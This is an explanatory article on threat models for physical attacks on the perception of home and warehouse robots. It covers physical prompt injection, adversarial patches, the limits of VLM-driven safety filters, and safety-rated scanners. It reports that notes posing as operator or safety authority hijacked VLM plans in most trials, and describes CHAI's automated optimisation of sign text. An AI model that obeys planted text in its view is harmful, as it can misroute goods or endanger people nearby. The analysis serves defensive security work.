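# Realistic threat models for physical attacks on the perception of home and warehouse robots

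## How a robot's view of a scene becomes action, and what a threat model must state

A physical attack on robot perception is an attempt to change what a robot does by placing something in view of its cameras, such as a printed sign, a patterned patch or an altered everyday object. The attacker need not touch the robot or its software. Such attacks have drawn more research in recent years because many newer robots interpret their surroundings with large models trained on images and text. These models can read text, infer what a scene calls for and help turn the result into movement. The danger in a particular building depends on who could get an object in front of the robot, what that person would have to know, and whether anything else in the machine would catch the error. Security engineers describe that person in a threat model, which states who the attacker is and their goals, access,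 knowledge and budget.

One example is a warehouse robot that carries totes of goods from storage shelves to packing tables, along aisles where people also walk. Besides its cameras, it may have a safety-rated scanner, a certified distance sensor that slows or stops the robot when something enters a set zone, without recognising what it is. Another example is a home robot with arms and a wheeled base that clears a kitchen after dinner. It puts dishes in the sink, food in the fridge and rubbish in the bin, in a room not designed for robots. Robots have already done this kind of work outside the laboratory. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) reports tests in three real homes that were absent from the model's training data, where robots put dishes in sinks, items in drawers and laundry in baskets.

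### Three roles for learned vision

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security and privacy research on robots built around large pretrained models, describes such a robot as a chain of modules. Perception turns the state of the world into observations. Planning turns an instruction and those observations into steps, a policy chooses the next action, a control module converts the action into feasible motor commands, and the hardware carries them out. Learned vision can enter this chain at several points, and the consequences of misleading it depend on which point.

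A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can do the planning. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a VLM breaks a request into steps, passes each step to another model as a sentence, and checks whether it has succeeded before moving on. To pack a suitcase for London, for example, the planner consults the travel itinerary and a weather forecast, then issues an instruction to pack the rain jacket. Google has since announced newer models for planning and movement (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*; Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). In the kitchen, a planning error is a wrong instruction, such as to put a clean bowl in the bin, which the rest of the robot may then carry out competently. The planner can also mistake an unfinished step for a finished one and go on to the next.

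A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the VLA controls an arm by outputting a velocity, a rotation and a gripper command at every time step. There may be no written plan for a person or a program to inspect, although the VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* can write short reasoning steps before it moves. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that errors can compound because a mistaken movement changes the camera's viewpoint, and the model uses the new view to choose the next movement. A single misread photograph is therefore weak evidence about what a robot would do. A closed-loop test, in which the robot acts on what it sees and then sees the result, provides better evidence.

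A VLM can also name hazards for a safety filter, which is software that changes or blocks any planned movement that would break a stated constraint. The VLM lists what the robot should keep away from, but it doesn't choose the task or move the arm. Engineers like this arrangement partly because they can add it to an existing VLA without retraining. It also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it is easy to assume the guarantee covers more than it does.

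### What a safety filter guarantees

The filters in question use control barrier functions, whose standard form Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out. Let $x$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and let $h(x)$ be a number that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary of safety and negative beyond it. A robot that starts with $h(x) \geq 0$ stays safe as long as every movement satisfies

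$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is a function that equals zero at zero and rises with $h$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = kh$, with $k$ a positive constant.

Suppose $h$ is the distance in metres from the warehouse robot to the edge of a keep-out zone around a parked pallet, and $k$ is 1 per second. Two metres from the edge, the robot may approach it at up to 2 metres per second. At half a metre, the limit falls to 0.5 metres per second, and at the edge the robot may not move any closer. The filter leaves a planned movement unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest permitted movement.

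All of this assumes that $h$ describes the real hazard. The software has only an estimate, $\hat{h}$, computed from the vision stage's identification of an object and its location. The filter keeps $\hat{h}$ at or above zero, but the robot is safe only if every state with $\hat{h}(x) \geq 0$ also has $h(x) \geq 0$, which the filter's calculation cannot establish. Suppose the home robot is reaching past a glass jug and the VLM identifies a cereal box as the obstacle. The filter correctly keeps the arm clear of the box, but it has no constraint for the jug, so it allows a movement that knocks the jug over. If the VLM instead detects a hazard across an empty aisle, the warehouse robot will wait unnecessarily.

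Experiments by Hu and colleagues show how much collision avoidance depends on this assumption, even without an attacker. In their system, AEGIS, a VLM takes the task and a camera image and names the single most critical obstacle. A detector finds that object in the image, depth data place it in space, and the software fits ellipsoids around the obstacle and the gripper. The barrier function measures the gap between them. The proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle assumes accurate identification and ellipsoids that fully enclose the real objects. Across 1,600 simulated episodes with the arm's full range of movement, AEGIS raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, which still leaves collisions in about three episodes in ten. The researchers attribute these mainly to perception errors, including misidentified obstacles, and partly to the filter protecting only the gripper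 rather than the whole arm.

Dropping the naming step and using a filter that works from shapes alone would give up protection that homes need, because many hazards don't involve collisions. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a remotely controlled arm with rules such as keeping a cup of water away from the space above a laptop. In a scene with a laptop and books, the arm carrying water broke at least one constraint in 59.4% of time steps without a filter and 41.9% with a geometry-only filter. It broke none with a filter that also used the meaning of objects. Their vision system supplied object labels as text to a language model, which identified the dangerous combinations.

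The zero counts only violations of constraints that the system had generated for itself, so a laptop wrongly labelled as a book could get wet without adding to the count. The language model's hazard lists were also imperfect. On a benchmark of more than 50 constraints, the better of two prompting methods found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of what it listed was correct. Unnecessary constraints make a robot overcautious, which is usually less harmful than missing a real hazard, the error an attacker would try to cause.

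Newer work gives learned models more influence over the constraint. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses VLMs in barrier functions for mobile robots, which is close to the warehouse case. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies a single learned filter that takes its constraints as sentences. Such filters could cover many more hazards than a fixed list of shapes, but their protection also depends on more things that an attacker might influence.

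### The parts of a threat model

A robot can break the same jug whether it misreads the scene naturally or because someone caused the misreading. An attacker has an aim and limited resources, and a threat model must describe that person in enough detail for readers to judge whether such a person exists. The table gives the six parts for two invented attackers.

| Part | What it states | Warehouse example | Home example |
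|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome the attacker wants | The robot stops in the main aisle at a busy hour | The robot throws away something valuable |
| Access | Where they can be, for how long, and which systems they can reach | The loading bay, during deliveries | The kitchen, for one evening |
| Knowledge | What they know about the model, the robot and its routine | The robot passes the bay every few minutes | The robot's brand, and when it clears the counter |
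| Means | Their skills and equipment | An office printer | A laptop and craft materials |
| Cost | The money, time and effort they must spend | Under an hour | Several days of preparation |
| Risk of being caught | The chance that someone identifies them, and what would follow | Cameras and sign-in records cover the bay | The host can list every guest |

The attacker's goal needs the most exact wording, because the attack success rate is the share of trials that meet it. The task success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes its assigned task. A patch that makes the home robot fumble every cup lowers the task success rate, but it may be useless to an attacker who wants the robot to put one particular cup in the bin.

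Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute how each pixel affects its output. An attacker with black-box access lacks the weights. Some black-box attackers can still send the target images and observe its outputs, while others cannot, so a threat model should state which it assumes. An attacker without the weights may also design an attack on a surrogate, a model they do have, and hope it also works on the target. Gong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also use an intermediate gray-box level for attackers who know, for instance, the model's architecture but lack full access.

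Physical access to a robot's surroundings is separate from access to its model, and an attacker may have one without the other. A cleaner may be free to hang a notice anywhere in the warehouse without knowing which model the robot runs, while a researcher in another country may have the model's weights but no way into the building. Far fewer people can carry out an attack that requires both kinds of access than one that requires only one of them.

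The resources an attack takes also don't determine the attacker's risk of being caught. Liu and colleagues recommend that experimenters report the number of queries, the attacker's privileges, the effort of physical deployment and how conspicuous the attack is. An attacker who uses an inconspicuous object can still be caught. A plain printed notice, for example, may attract no attention until after an accident, when someone checks the footage to see who put it up.

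### Misplaced authority and misperception

Physical prompt injection occurs when a model treats readable text placed in a scene as an instruction. For example, the warehouse robot might change its route after its camera captures a sign whose wording amounts to an order. The model reads the sign correctly but wrongly gives it a supervisor's authority. An adversarial patch instead makes the model misperceive the scene. It is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err, so a sign carrying one could make the model report a clear aisle where a pallet stands.

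Liu and colleagues distinguish these attacks by which part of the system the attacker corrupts first. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Sturdier vision may help against a patch, but it does nothing about a sign that the model already reads correctly. Screening text for malicious content is also a poor fit, since an injected instruction can be worded innocently. The warehouse also cannot have its robot ignore all writing, because the robot should use the information on shelf labels and wet-floor notices. The designer has to decide what the text in a scene is allowed to influence. For example, it might inform the robot's description of the aisle but not replace the assigned destination. Some attacks are harder to classify. In TRAP, which the survey describes, a patch enters through perception but targets the written reasoning that a VLA produces before it moves.

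Two other routes can cause the same wrong movement but belong in separate threat models. Someone who tampers with training data or model weights can plant a response that a particular object later triggers. This may look like a physical attack when it happens, but it depends on earlier access through the people and companies that supplied the model. Someone who takes over the robot's software, network connection or cloud account may be able to send commands directly, without deceiving a camera. These routes require different skills and different defences, such as checking where a model came from or securing credentials. Evidence that one of them works therefore doesn't show that a visitor with a printed sign could cause the same movement.

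### Five conditions for harm

For a physical attack on perception to cause harm, five things have to happen:

1. Someone tries it.
2. The object comes into the robot's view.
3. The model errs in the way the attacker needs.
4. The error changes what the robot does.
5. Nothing independent stops the result.

Write these events as $T$, $V$, $E$, $A$ and $U$. The probability of harm is

$$P(T) \times P(V \mid T) \times P(E \mid T,V) \times P(A \mid T,V,E) \times P(U \mid T,V,E,A).$$

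The vertical bar means "given", so each factor after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened. Multiplying the probabilities without these conditions generally gives the wrong result, because the events influence one another. An attacker who has watched the warehouse robot will choose a spot on its route, so the object is far more likely to come into view than a sheet of paper left in a random place.

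Safeguards raise the same problem with larger consequences. In an invented example, a single attempt has a 50% chance of bringing the object into view, a 60% chance that the planner then errs, and a 50% chance that the error changes the robot's action. If a safety filter stops 95% of ordinary dangerous movements, applying that rate to the attack gives a probability of harm of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.75%. But if the filter relies on the misled VLM to identify hazards, it might stop only 40% of the movements the attack causes. The probability of harm is then 9%, twelve times as high. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that monitors may share a planner's weakness if they use the same model family, style of prompt or corrupted account of the scene.

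Published success rates have to be used at the right step of this calculation. An experimenter who mounts a patch in front of a camera has made the first two conditions true by design, so the result doesn't measure how often anyone would try. Liu and colleagues distinguish success in planning, where the robot's plan meets the attacker's goal, from success in execution, where the final state of the world meets it. The two rates can differ widely because a robot may be unable to reach the target, lack the necessary skill, or run into a collision constraint. A planning rate must still be multiplied by the probability that the action changes. An execution rate already includes that probability and the effect of any safeguards that were running, so multiplying by them again would count them twice.

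The last condition also depends on the attacker's goal. A scanner that halts the warehouse robot before it reaches a person prevents an injury, whatever the VLM reported, but the same halt completes the attack if the attacker wanted to block the aisle. In the kitchen, a distance sensor would not stop the robot from gently lowering a good bowl into the bin.

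## What deployed robots use to see and to stop

Warehouse vehicles built to current safety standards avoid running people over by using a sensor and controller that are separate from any VLM and cannot read printed signs. Home robots have much less protection of this kind. Some new warehouse machines also use learned vision to detect people, which makes their safety stop less independent.

### Warehouse vehicles

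ISO 3691-4 is the main safety standard for driverless warehouse vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published the current edition in June 2023, with clauses on detecting people in a vehicle's path and on preparing the areas where it drives. A revision is in progress, and DIN, the German standards body, invited comments on the draft until 9 September 2026 (*ISO/DIS 3691-4*, 2026).

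According to Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from a maker of safety equipment, the 2020 edition required the systems for braking, detecting people and emergency stopping to each reach performance level d, on a scale from a to e. Level d means that the chance of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour of operation. The rating concerns faults in the safety system itself, so it doesn't cover hazards that the sensor cannot measure.

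Many vehicles detect people with a safety-rated scanner, which sends out pulses of infrared light and times their return. If $t$ is the round-trip time and $c$ is the speed of light, the distance to the object is $d = ct/2$. A pulse reflected by a shin three metres away returns after about 20 nanoseconds. The vehicle stops when the scanner detects a reflection from inside a zone called the protective field. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) sets requirements for devices that respond to diffuse reflection, the light that ordinary surfaces scatter. A printed pattern may change a VLM's description of a sheet of paper, but it doesn't change the paper's distance, which is what the scanner measures.

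The protective field has to be longer than the distance the vehicle needs to stop, which is

$$s = v t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. Take an invented vehicle with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second it needs 1.2 metres to stop, and at 0.3 metres per second it needs only 12 centimetres. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, makes the related point that a vehicle with only a contact bumper must drive slowly, while a scanner detects people early enough to allow much higher speeds.

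The same scanner can also help the vehicle navigate. In an example from Pilz, a vehicle uses one safety scanner and open-source software to monitor its surroundings, build a map and steer around obstacles. Only the monitoring is safety-rated. The vehicle has to stop for a person in the middle of the aisle, but the unrated software may steer around a person standing to one side if the vehicle can keep 500 millimetres clear on both sides. Any stretch where the route passes between 100 and 500 millimetres from the wall is an "operating hazard zone", with extra warnings and a speed limit of 1.2 metres per second.

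A planner that misinterprets this aisle could choose a bad route, but the scanner would still stop the vehicle once the person entered the active field. However, the vehicle may shrink that field and slow down to get past. If unrated software could select the smaller field without enforcing the lower speed, a perception error would weaken the stop as well as the route. Pilz therefore tells installers to verify both field switching and the speed change, and to examine how anyone can override a safety function.

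Scanners also have blind spots even when no one is attacking them. A typical scanner covers a single flat plane near the floor. SICK's *High-tech integration made easy* (2023) promotes a safety-rated 3D camera partly because it detects obstacles above that plane. A vehicle's own load can also block the scanner's view. Robotics & Automation News' *Sick launches AGV forklift safety solution* (2018) describes a forklift system that may continue at 0.3 metres per second when its load blocks the protective field. The low speed compensates for the missing view without requiring the vehicle to recognise anything.

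In many Amazon warehouses, shelf-carrying robots work inside a fenced area that people normally stay out of, and they find their position from coded markers on the floor. Where the gates have interlocks, opening one stops the machines inside. An outsider would have to get past the fence to put anything in front of these robots, and the robots don't need a model that interprets scenes to drive. Vehicles in areas shared with people don't need a VLM for mapping or for the rated stop either. Their makers seldom publish enough to show whether a VLM labels obstacles, assigns jobs or chooses routes.

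### Cameras that can mute a scanner

Halos for Robotics, a safety platform that NVIDIA launched on 22 June 2026, includes a reference design for autonomous forklifts that load trailers (NVIDIA, 2026). According to NVIDIA, a forklift's onboard sensors can misidentify cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, which slows the machine to a crawl or stops it. The design adds cameras mounted around the loading area and an AI system that tracks people and vehicles. The system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions while the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, and restores them when a worker steps into the area.

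When the scanner is muted, an attacker has to fool only the cameras, not a second sensor that works on a different principle. Muting also raises the chance of missing a person without any attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that the cameras miss 2% of people who enter and the onboard scanner misses 0.1%. If either can stop the forklift and their errors are independent, both miss a person 0.002% of the time. With the scanner muted, the miss rate is the cameras' 2%.

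NVIDIA's design combines events from different cameras, discards late ones and requires high confidence before acting. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, failing lights and images unlike those the model learned from, and restores the onboard functions when it finds them. The final decision is computed on an isolated part of the chip, and the certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. Most of these checks deal with degraded images. NVIDIA's description includes no test with a clear, well-lit view of an object made to mislead the detector.

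*Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Bearman in EHS Today, opposes this direction in its title. The argument for the cameras is that scanners inside a trailer stop the work so often that somebody will want them muted anyway. That is a real problem, but slowing down also solves it, as in the 2018 forklift system. Slowing down reduces throughput but does not depend on recognition.

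### Picking arms

Arms that pick goods usually rely on cameras, often with depth sensing, to find each item and a place to grip it. Learned vision has more to do here than anywhere else in a warehouse, and the volumes are large. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet, which empties trailers and containers, now handles about 800,000 cases a week. Such counts don't show which models choose the boxes or the grips. It could be a VLA or a much narrower detector, and printed text would affect the two very differently.

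People near a robot arm depend on other equipment for their safety. A new edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the European Union recognised it under its machinery law on 7 September 2026. The standard requires a protective stop, which halts the arm when a scanner or other device detects someone, and an emergency stop, which a person triggers. The default is level d for the protective stop and level c for the emergency stop, but designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. The robot must also have a reduced-speed function that limits it to 250 millimetres per second.

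Some robot arms work without a fence because they limit the force of any contact. The 2025 edition sets limits on pressure, which matters for sharp edges, and on force, which matters for broad surfaces such as the side of the robot arm. It treats clamping a worker's hand separately from pushing an upper arm that can move away. These limits apply regardless of what the cameras detect. They protect the worker beside the robot, but a perception error can still damage goods, for example if a misread label leads the robot to put a fragile box at the bottom of a stack.

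### Humanoid pilots

The separation between recognising and stopping is changing fastest in humanoids. The best-documented case is Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics that carries bins and totes. Agility's *Built for the Real World* describes how the stopping system developed. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot could fall if it lost contact with it. Later versions have an onboard controller that can step in when the main software makes a bad decision, and a stop that brings the robot to rest before cutting the power. According to The Robot Report, the onboard controller's safety functions are at level d.

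Agility judged that this was still not enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. At a Schaeffler car-parts factory, the robot has no means of detecting people and works behind plexiglass. A visitor who held up a sign might conceivably confuse the robot, but the plexiglass would keep it from reaching them.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, should remove the barrier. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect when people are near, then stops or sits down if necessary. The person detection runs on NVIDIA's Halos hardware. In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility says that such a robot must first recognise that it is approaching a human, "not a stone pillar". A cart with a scanner stops for both, so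 it does not need to tell them apart. A robot that treats them differently can work more freely near pillars, but it might confuse the two.

Agility says it will measure how its detection models fail and monitor them after deployment. It is having NVIDIA's inspection laboratory review the software before certification by an outside body. But it has published few details about the AI models in Digit, so outsiders can't tell whether a VLM or VLA chooses the robot's tasks, or how much the person detector shares with the rest of the robot's vision system.

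The fenced version will remain in use for a while. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO will start using Digit 4 at two more sites early in 2027 and move to Digit 5 later. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO also plans to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, if trials beginning in 2027 first validate safety and security. Google DeepMind has run its Gemini Robotics models on Apollo in research, so it is plausible, but not established, that the robots in these warehouses will run a VLA.

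No finished international standard covers humanoids and other robots that must balance to stay upright. The engineering association IEEE (2025) points out in a report on humanoid standards that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when still. A humanoid can't be made safe by cutting its power, as a cart can, because it would fall. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that balance actively, but the text was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a company taking part, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to 2028.

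### Robots in homes

The industrial standards don't cover home robots. ISO 10218-1 excludes consumer products and service robots (ISO, 2025), and the draft revision of ISO 3691-4 excludes vehicles meant for public zones and refers readers to ISO 13482 (ISO, 2026). ISO 13482 dates from 2014, and its replacement was in the approval phase in June 2026. The replacement covers service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. A home robot can therefore follow an international safety standard, but it may not have the level-d scanner of a warehouse vehicle.

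Robot vacuum cleaners are by far the most common home robots. They typically navigate using a small spinning laser or a camera, and a record of how far their wheels have turned. A bumper detects contact, and downward-facing sensors stop the robot at the top of a staircase. Many models don't distinguish people from other obstacles. They rely mostly on being low, light and slow to limit harm in a collision, much as an industrial cart relies on its bumper. Some recent models also use a camera to recognise cables, shoes or pet mess and steer around them. Fooling that recognition would usually leave a patch of floor dirty or a cable wound around the brush.

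General-purpose home robots have arms and can do more damage. The robotics company 1X opened orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025 and told customers they could book an employee to guide the robot remotely through chores it couldn't do alone. NEO's light, soft body limits the force of a collision. Figure, which also plans to put robots in homes, describes the model that controls its humanoids as a vision-language-action model (VLA). In Stacker, Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst predicts that household humanoids are more than ten years away. NEO's sale contradicts that forecast unless he means robots that meet something like an industrial safety standard.

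A remote operator is an uncertain safeguard. Someone watching the video may see at once that an instruction taped to a cupboard is absurd. But the operator sees only through the robot's cameras, cannot feel whether an object is hot or heavy, and may not be watching when the robot works by itself. Intruders can also attack the video link. Makers disclose too little about how often operators take over, why they do, and whether they can stop the robot after the connection fails. They also disclose too little about which stopping functions run separately from the main model and what reliability level those functions meet.

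The table summarises the arrangements, with the two generations of Digit standing for the humanoid pilots.

| Robot | Finds its way with | Protects people with | VLM or VLA use | What can stop it independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a fenced area | Floor markers or a map | A fence | Unnecessary for driving; other uses seldom disclosed | Gate interlocks, emergency stop |
| Vehicle in a shared area | Laser map, sometimes with cameras | Safety-rated scanner | Unnecessary for driving; other uses seldom disclosed | Scanner and rated brakes |
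| Picking arm | Cameras that locate items | Fence, scanner or force limits | Possible in choosing items and grips; seldom disclosed | Protective stop, emergency stop |
| Digit 4 | Onboard cameras and other sensors | Physical barrier | Undisclosed | Barrier, onboard safety controller |
| Digit 5 | Onboard cameras and other sensors | AI person detection | Undisclosed | Safety controller, which relies on that detection |
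| Vacuum cleaner | Laser or camera map | Low weight and speed, bumper | Some recognise objects, usually with narrower models | Bumper, stair sensors |
| Home humanoid | Mainly cameras | Soft body, low force | VLA in some designs | Off switch; other functions mostly undisclosed |

### One missed hazard in each building

If a VLM helps choose the route of the warehouse robot carrying totes, it might report an aisle clear while a worker is kneeling there to pick up a dropped label. The planner then sends the robot down the aisle at full speed. The robot brakes when its scanner detects light reflected from the worker's legs inside the protective field, so the VLM's error only delays the delivery.

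Suppose the home robot is clearing up after dinner and there is a steel pan on the hob. A hot pan and a cold one can look identical to an ordinary camera, so the model has to infer the temperature from context, such as a lit burner or rising steam. If it wrongly labels the pan as cold, the robot could hand it to a child who has asked to help. A distance sensor wouldn't prevent this, because the robot is supposed to touch the pan and come near people. A force limit wouldn't help either, because the robot hands the pan over gently. A safety filter like the one Brunke and colleagues built could forbid the handover, but only if the vision stage had labelled the pan as hot.

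A temperature sensor in the gripper would correct the mistake. An independent stop can catch a perception error when it measures the property that makes the situation dangerous, which is distance for a collision and temperature for a burn. No simple sensor can detect whether a bottle contains bleach, a bowl is an heirloom or a letter on the counter is rubbish, and these are the judgements people want a VLM to make.

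Such errors also happen in warehouses. The scanner doesn't detect that the robot has taken a tote of medicine to the wrong packing table, or that the tote is leaking. But a warehouse can barcode its totes and check them against a database, while few households keep a list of what is in the kitchen.

### Hiding a hazard and inventing one

An attacker can try to make a robot overlook a real hazard or respond to one that isn't there. Where a planner and a scanner can each halt the robot, hiding a person works only if both miss the person, but a false obstacle stops the robot if either one detects it. For example, a sign that makes the planner detect a blocked aisle in 30% of passes stops the robot in about 30% of passes, however good the scanner is. Adding more systems that can independently stop the robot makes hazards harder to hide but doesn't prevent these false stops.

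When a robot stops for an imaginary hazard, staff can see that it has stopped and go to find out why. It is also easier to halt a scanner-equipped vehicle by leaving a cardboard box in front of it, though the vehicle may recover quickly once the box is gone. According to an older manual for Omron's LD mobile robots, motor power returns automatically two seconds after a scanner's protective stop, whereas an emergency stop lasts until a person presses a button. An imaginary obstacle may hold the robot for longer, since staff who see an empty aisle don't know what to remove.

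Stopping can also cause harm. Pilz warns installers that vehicles may stop in front of emergency exits and that hard braking can make loads unstable. A home robot that freezes while holding a full pan over the floor is not in a safe state either.

Repeated false stops can also lead owners to weaken a robot's protection over time. NVIDIA cites mistaken obstacles as its reason for muting the onboard safety system inside trailers. An attacker who caused false stops for weeks would give a robot's owner a similar reason to loosen a threshold or shrink a protective field, and the robot might then fail to stop for a real hazard.

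## Printed instructions that require no knowledge of the model

An attacker may need only a sheet of paper, left in the robot's view, to send a tote to the wrong packing table. This attack, called physical prompt injection, exploits the robot's ability to read. Robot makers want that ability so that a robot can respond to labels such as "fragile" on a carton, but it also lets the robot read an order that a stranger has written on a card.

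### Why a model that reads labels may obey them

A VLM has no secure, separate channel for orders. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe its working as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big),$$

where $I$ is the camera image and $p$ is the operator's text. The functions $f_v$ and $f_t$ convert both into the same kind of numerical representation, and a language model, $f_l$, works on them together to produce the answer $y$. Words on a sign reach $f_l$ as part of the image, with nothing attached to record who wrote them. Software agents that read emails and web pages have the same weakness. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) attributes it to language models' inability to distinguish data from instructions reliably.

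An attacker doesn't need the model's weights to use a printed instruction. Unlike an adversarial patch, the same plain sentence can work on many models because they can all process written text. The attacker does need to put the sentence in the robot's view, which a visitor or a cleaner may be able to do.

### Twenty notes on a sorting table

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested notes that they wrote without any computation. They photographed a table with three coloured baskets and some plastic fruit and vegetables, then asked three VLMs what a robot arm should do. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. Each photograph included a printed note at the same spot on the table. There were 20 attack notes and a control note that wished the reader a nice day. The researchers combined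 these 21 notes with three table layouts, three wordings of the operator's command and the three models, and ran each combination ten times, for 5,670 trials.

In each trial the model received one still photograph and returned an item, a basket and a list of steps. No arm moved, so the results measure only planning. An attack succeeded if the model returned the item and basket that the note was meant to make it choose. Attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The control note never led to those choices, so the presence of writing alone did not cause them.

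The kind of note made a large difference. These are the success rates averaged over the three commands:

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic label, such as a sign for a collection area | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Direct contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| Notice posing as a system, operator or safety authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |

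The overall rates understate what a careful attacker could achieve, because they average over many notes that failed and an attacker needs only one that works. The most effective note, a fake operator's override, succeeded in 80% of trials across the three models. Even if the other two models followed it every time, Qwen must have followed it in about 40% of trials or more, which is at least eight times its overall rate.

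The attacks succeeded more often with the most detailed command than with the simplest. The simplest command asked for a fruit in the blue basket, a second specified a banana, and a third gave the whole sorting rule. Between the first command and the third, the success rate rose from 19.2% to 31.8% against GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 41.2% against Gemini. Notes that changed the sorting rule never worked with the two shorter commands, but with the full rule they succeeded in 20% of GPT-4o's trials and 38% of Gemini's. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives a note something to overwrite. That explains only part of GPT-4o's increase, since naming the banana had already raised its rate to 30.0%.

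The failure of generic labels is reassuring mainly for robots given precise instructions. All three commands specified the correct basket, either by name or through the rule, so a misleading label conflicted with a clear instruction. The experiment didn't test commands like "tidy the kitchen", which leave a home robot to work out where things go.

A label can also mislead a robot about what an object is. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested this in a simulated home, using printed words that could override the robot's visual recognition of objects. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes. Among the episodes that the robot completed in full, the attack made it pick up and deliver the wrong object 70.0% of the time. A precise command offers little protection against this attack, because the robot tries to follow the command with the wrong object.

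### What the models' explanations reveal

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful trials on the sorting table, the model's explanation mentioned the note. In one trial, GPT-4o reasoned that a notice had put the blue basket out of use, so the fruit had to go elsewhere. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the notes and knowingly deferred to them.

The explanations are good evidence that the models read the notes, but weaker evidence about why they complied. The researchers classified the explanations with a keyword search, and the required answer format put the explanation after the choice of item and basket, so it may be a justification for a choice already made. Even so, the models made these errors because they gave the notes authority they shouldn't have had, not because they saw poorly.

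The researchers attribute Qwen's low success rate to inattention rather than better judgement. Most of its explanations did not mention the note, but their figures suggest that it also rejected a larger share of the notes it mentioned than Gemini or GPT-4o did. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and complied in 90 trials, so it complied in only about a fifth of the trials where it mentioned the note. The same calculation gives about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o.

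### Using software to choose the words

Handwritten signs often fail when the scene strongly favours a different action. Burbano and colleagues held up a sign telling a driving system to move while pedestrians were crossing, and the system correctly stopped. When they changed only the sign's colours, the system went ahead.

Their method, CHAI, automates the search for a sign that works. A language model proposes short phrases, and the software pastes each one into sample images, queries the target VLM and uses the results to request better phrases. After collecting ten, it searches for the combination of phrase and colours, $\pi$, that maximises

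$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p, I_i^{\pi}) = y_i^{t}\big].$$

Here $I_i^{\pi}$ is the $i$-th image with the sign added, and $y_i^{t}$ is the answer the attacker wants. The sum counts the images on which the attack succeeds, so the search favours a sign that works from many viewpoints. The attacker can query the model as a black box and knows the standing instructions the robot's developer gave it, which is more than a casual visitor would have.

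The table shows how often the VLM gave the attacker's answer, with and without the sign.

| Test | Images | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | Simulated | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Choosing a car's next action | Real street photographs, sign added digitally | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
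| Finding a police car from a drone | Simulated | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Small robotic car, sign on the obstacle | Real camera, printed sign | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robotic car, sign beside the obstacle | Real camera, printed sign | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

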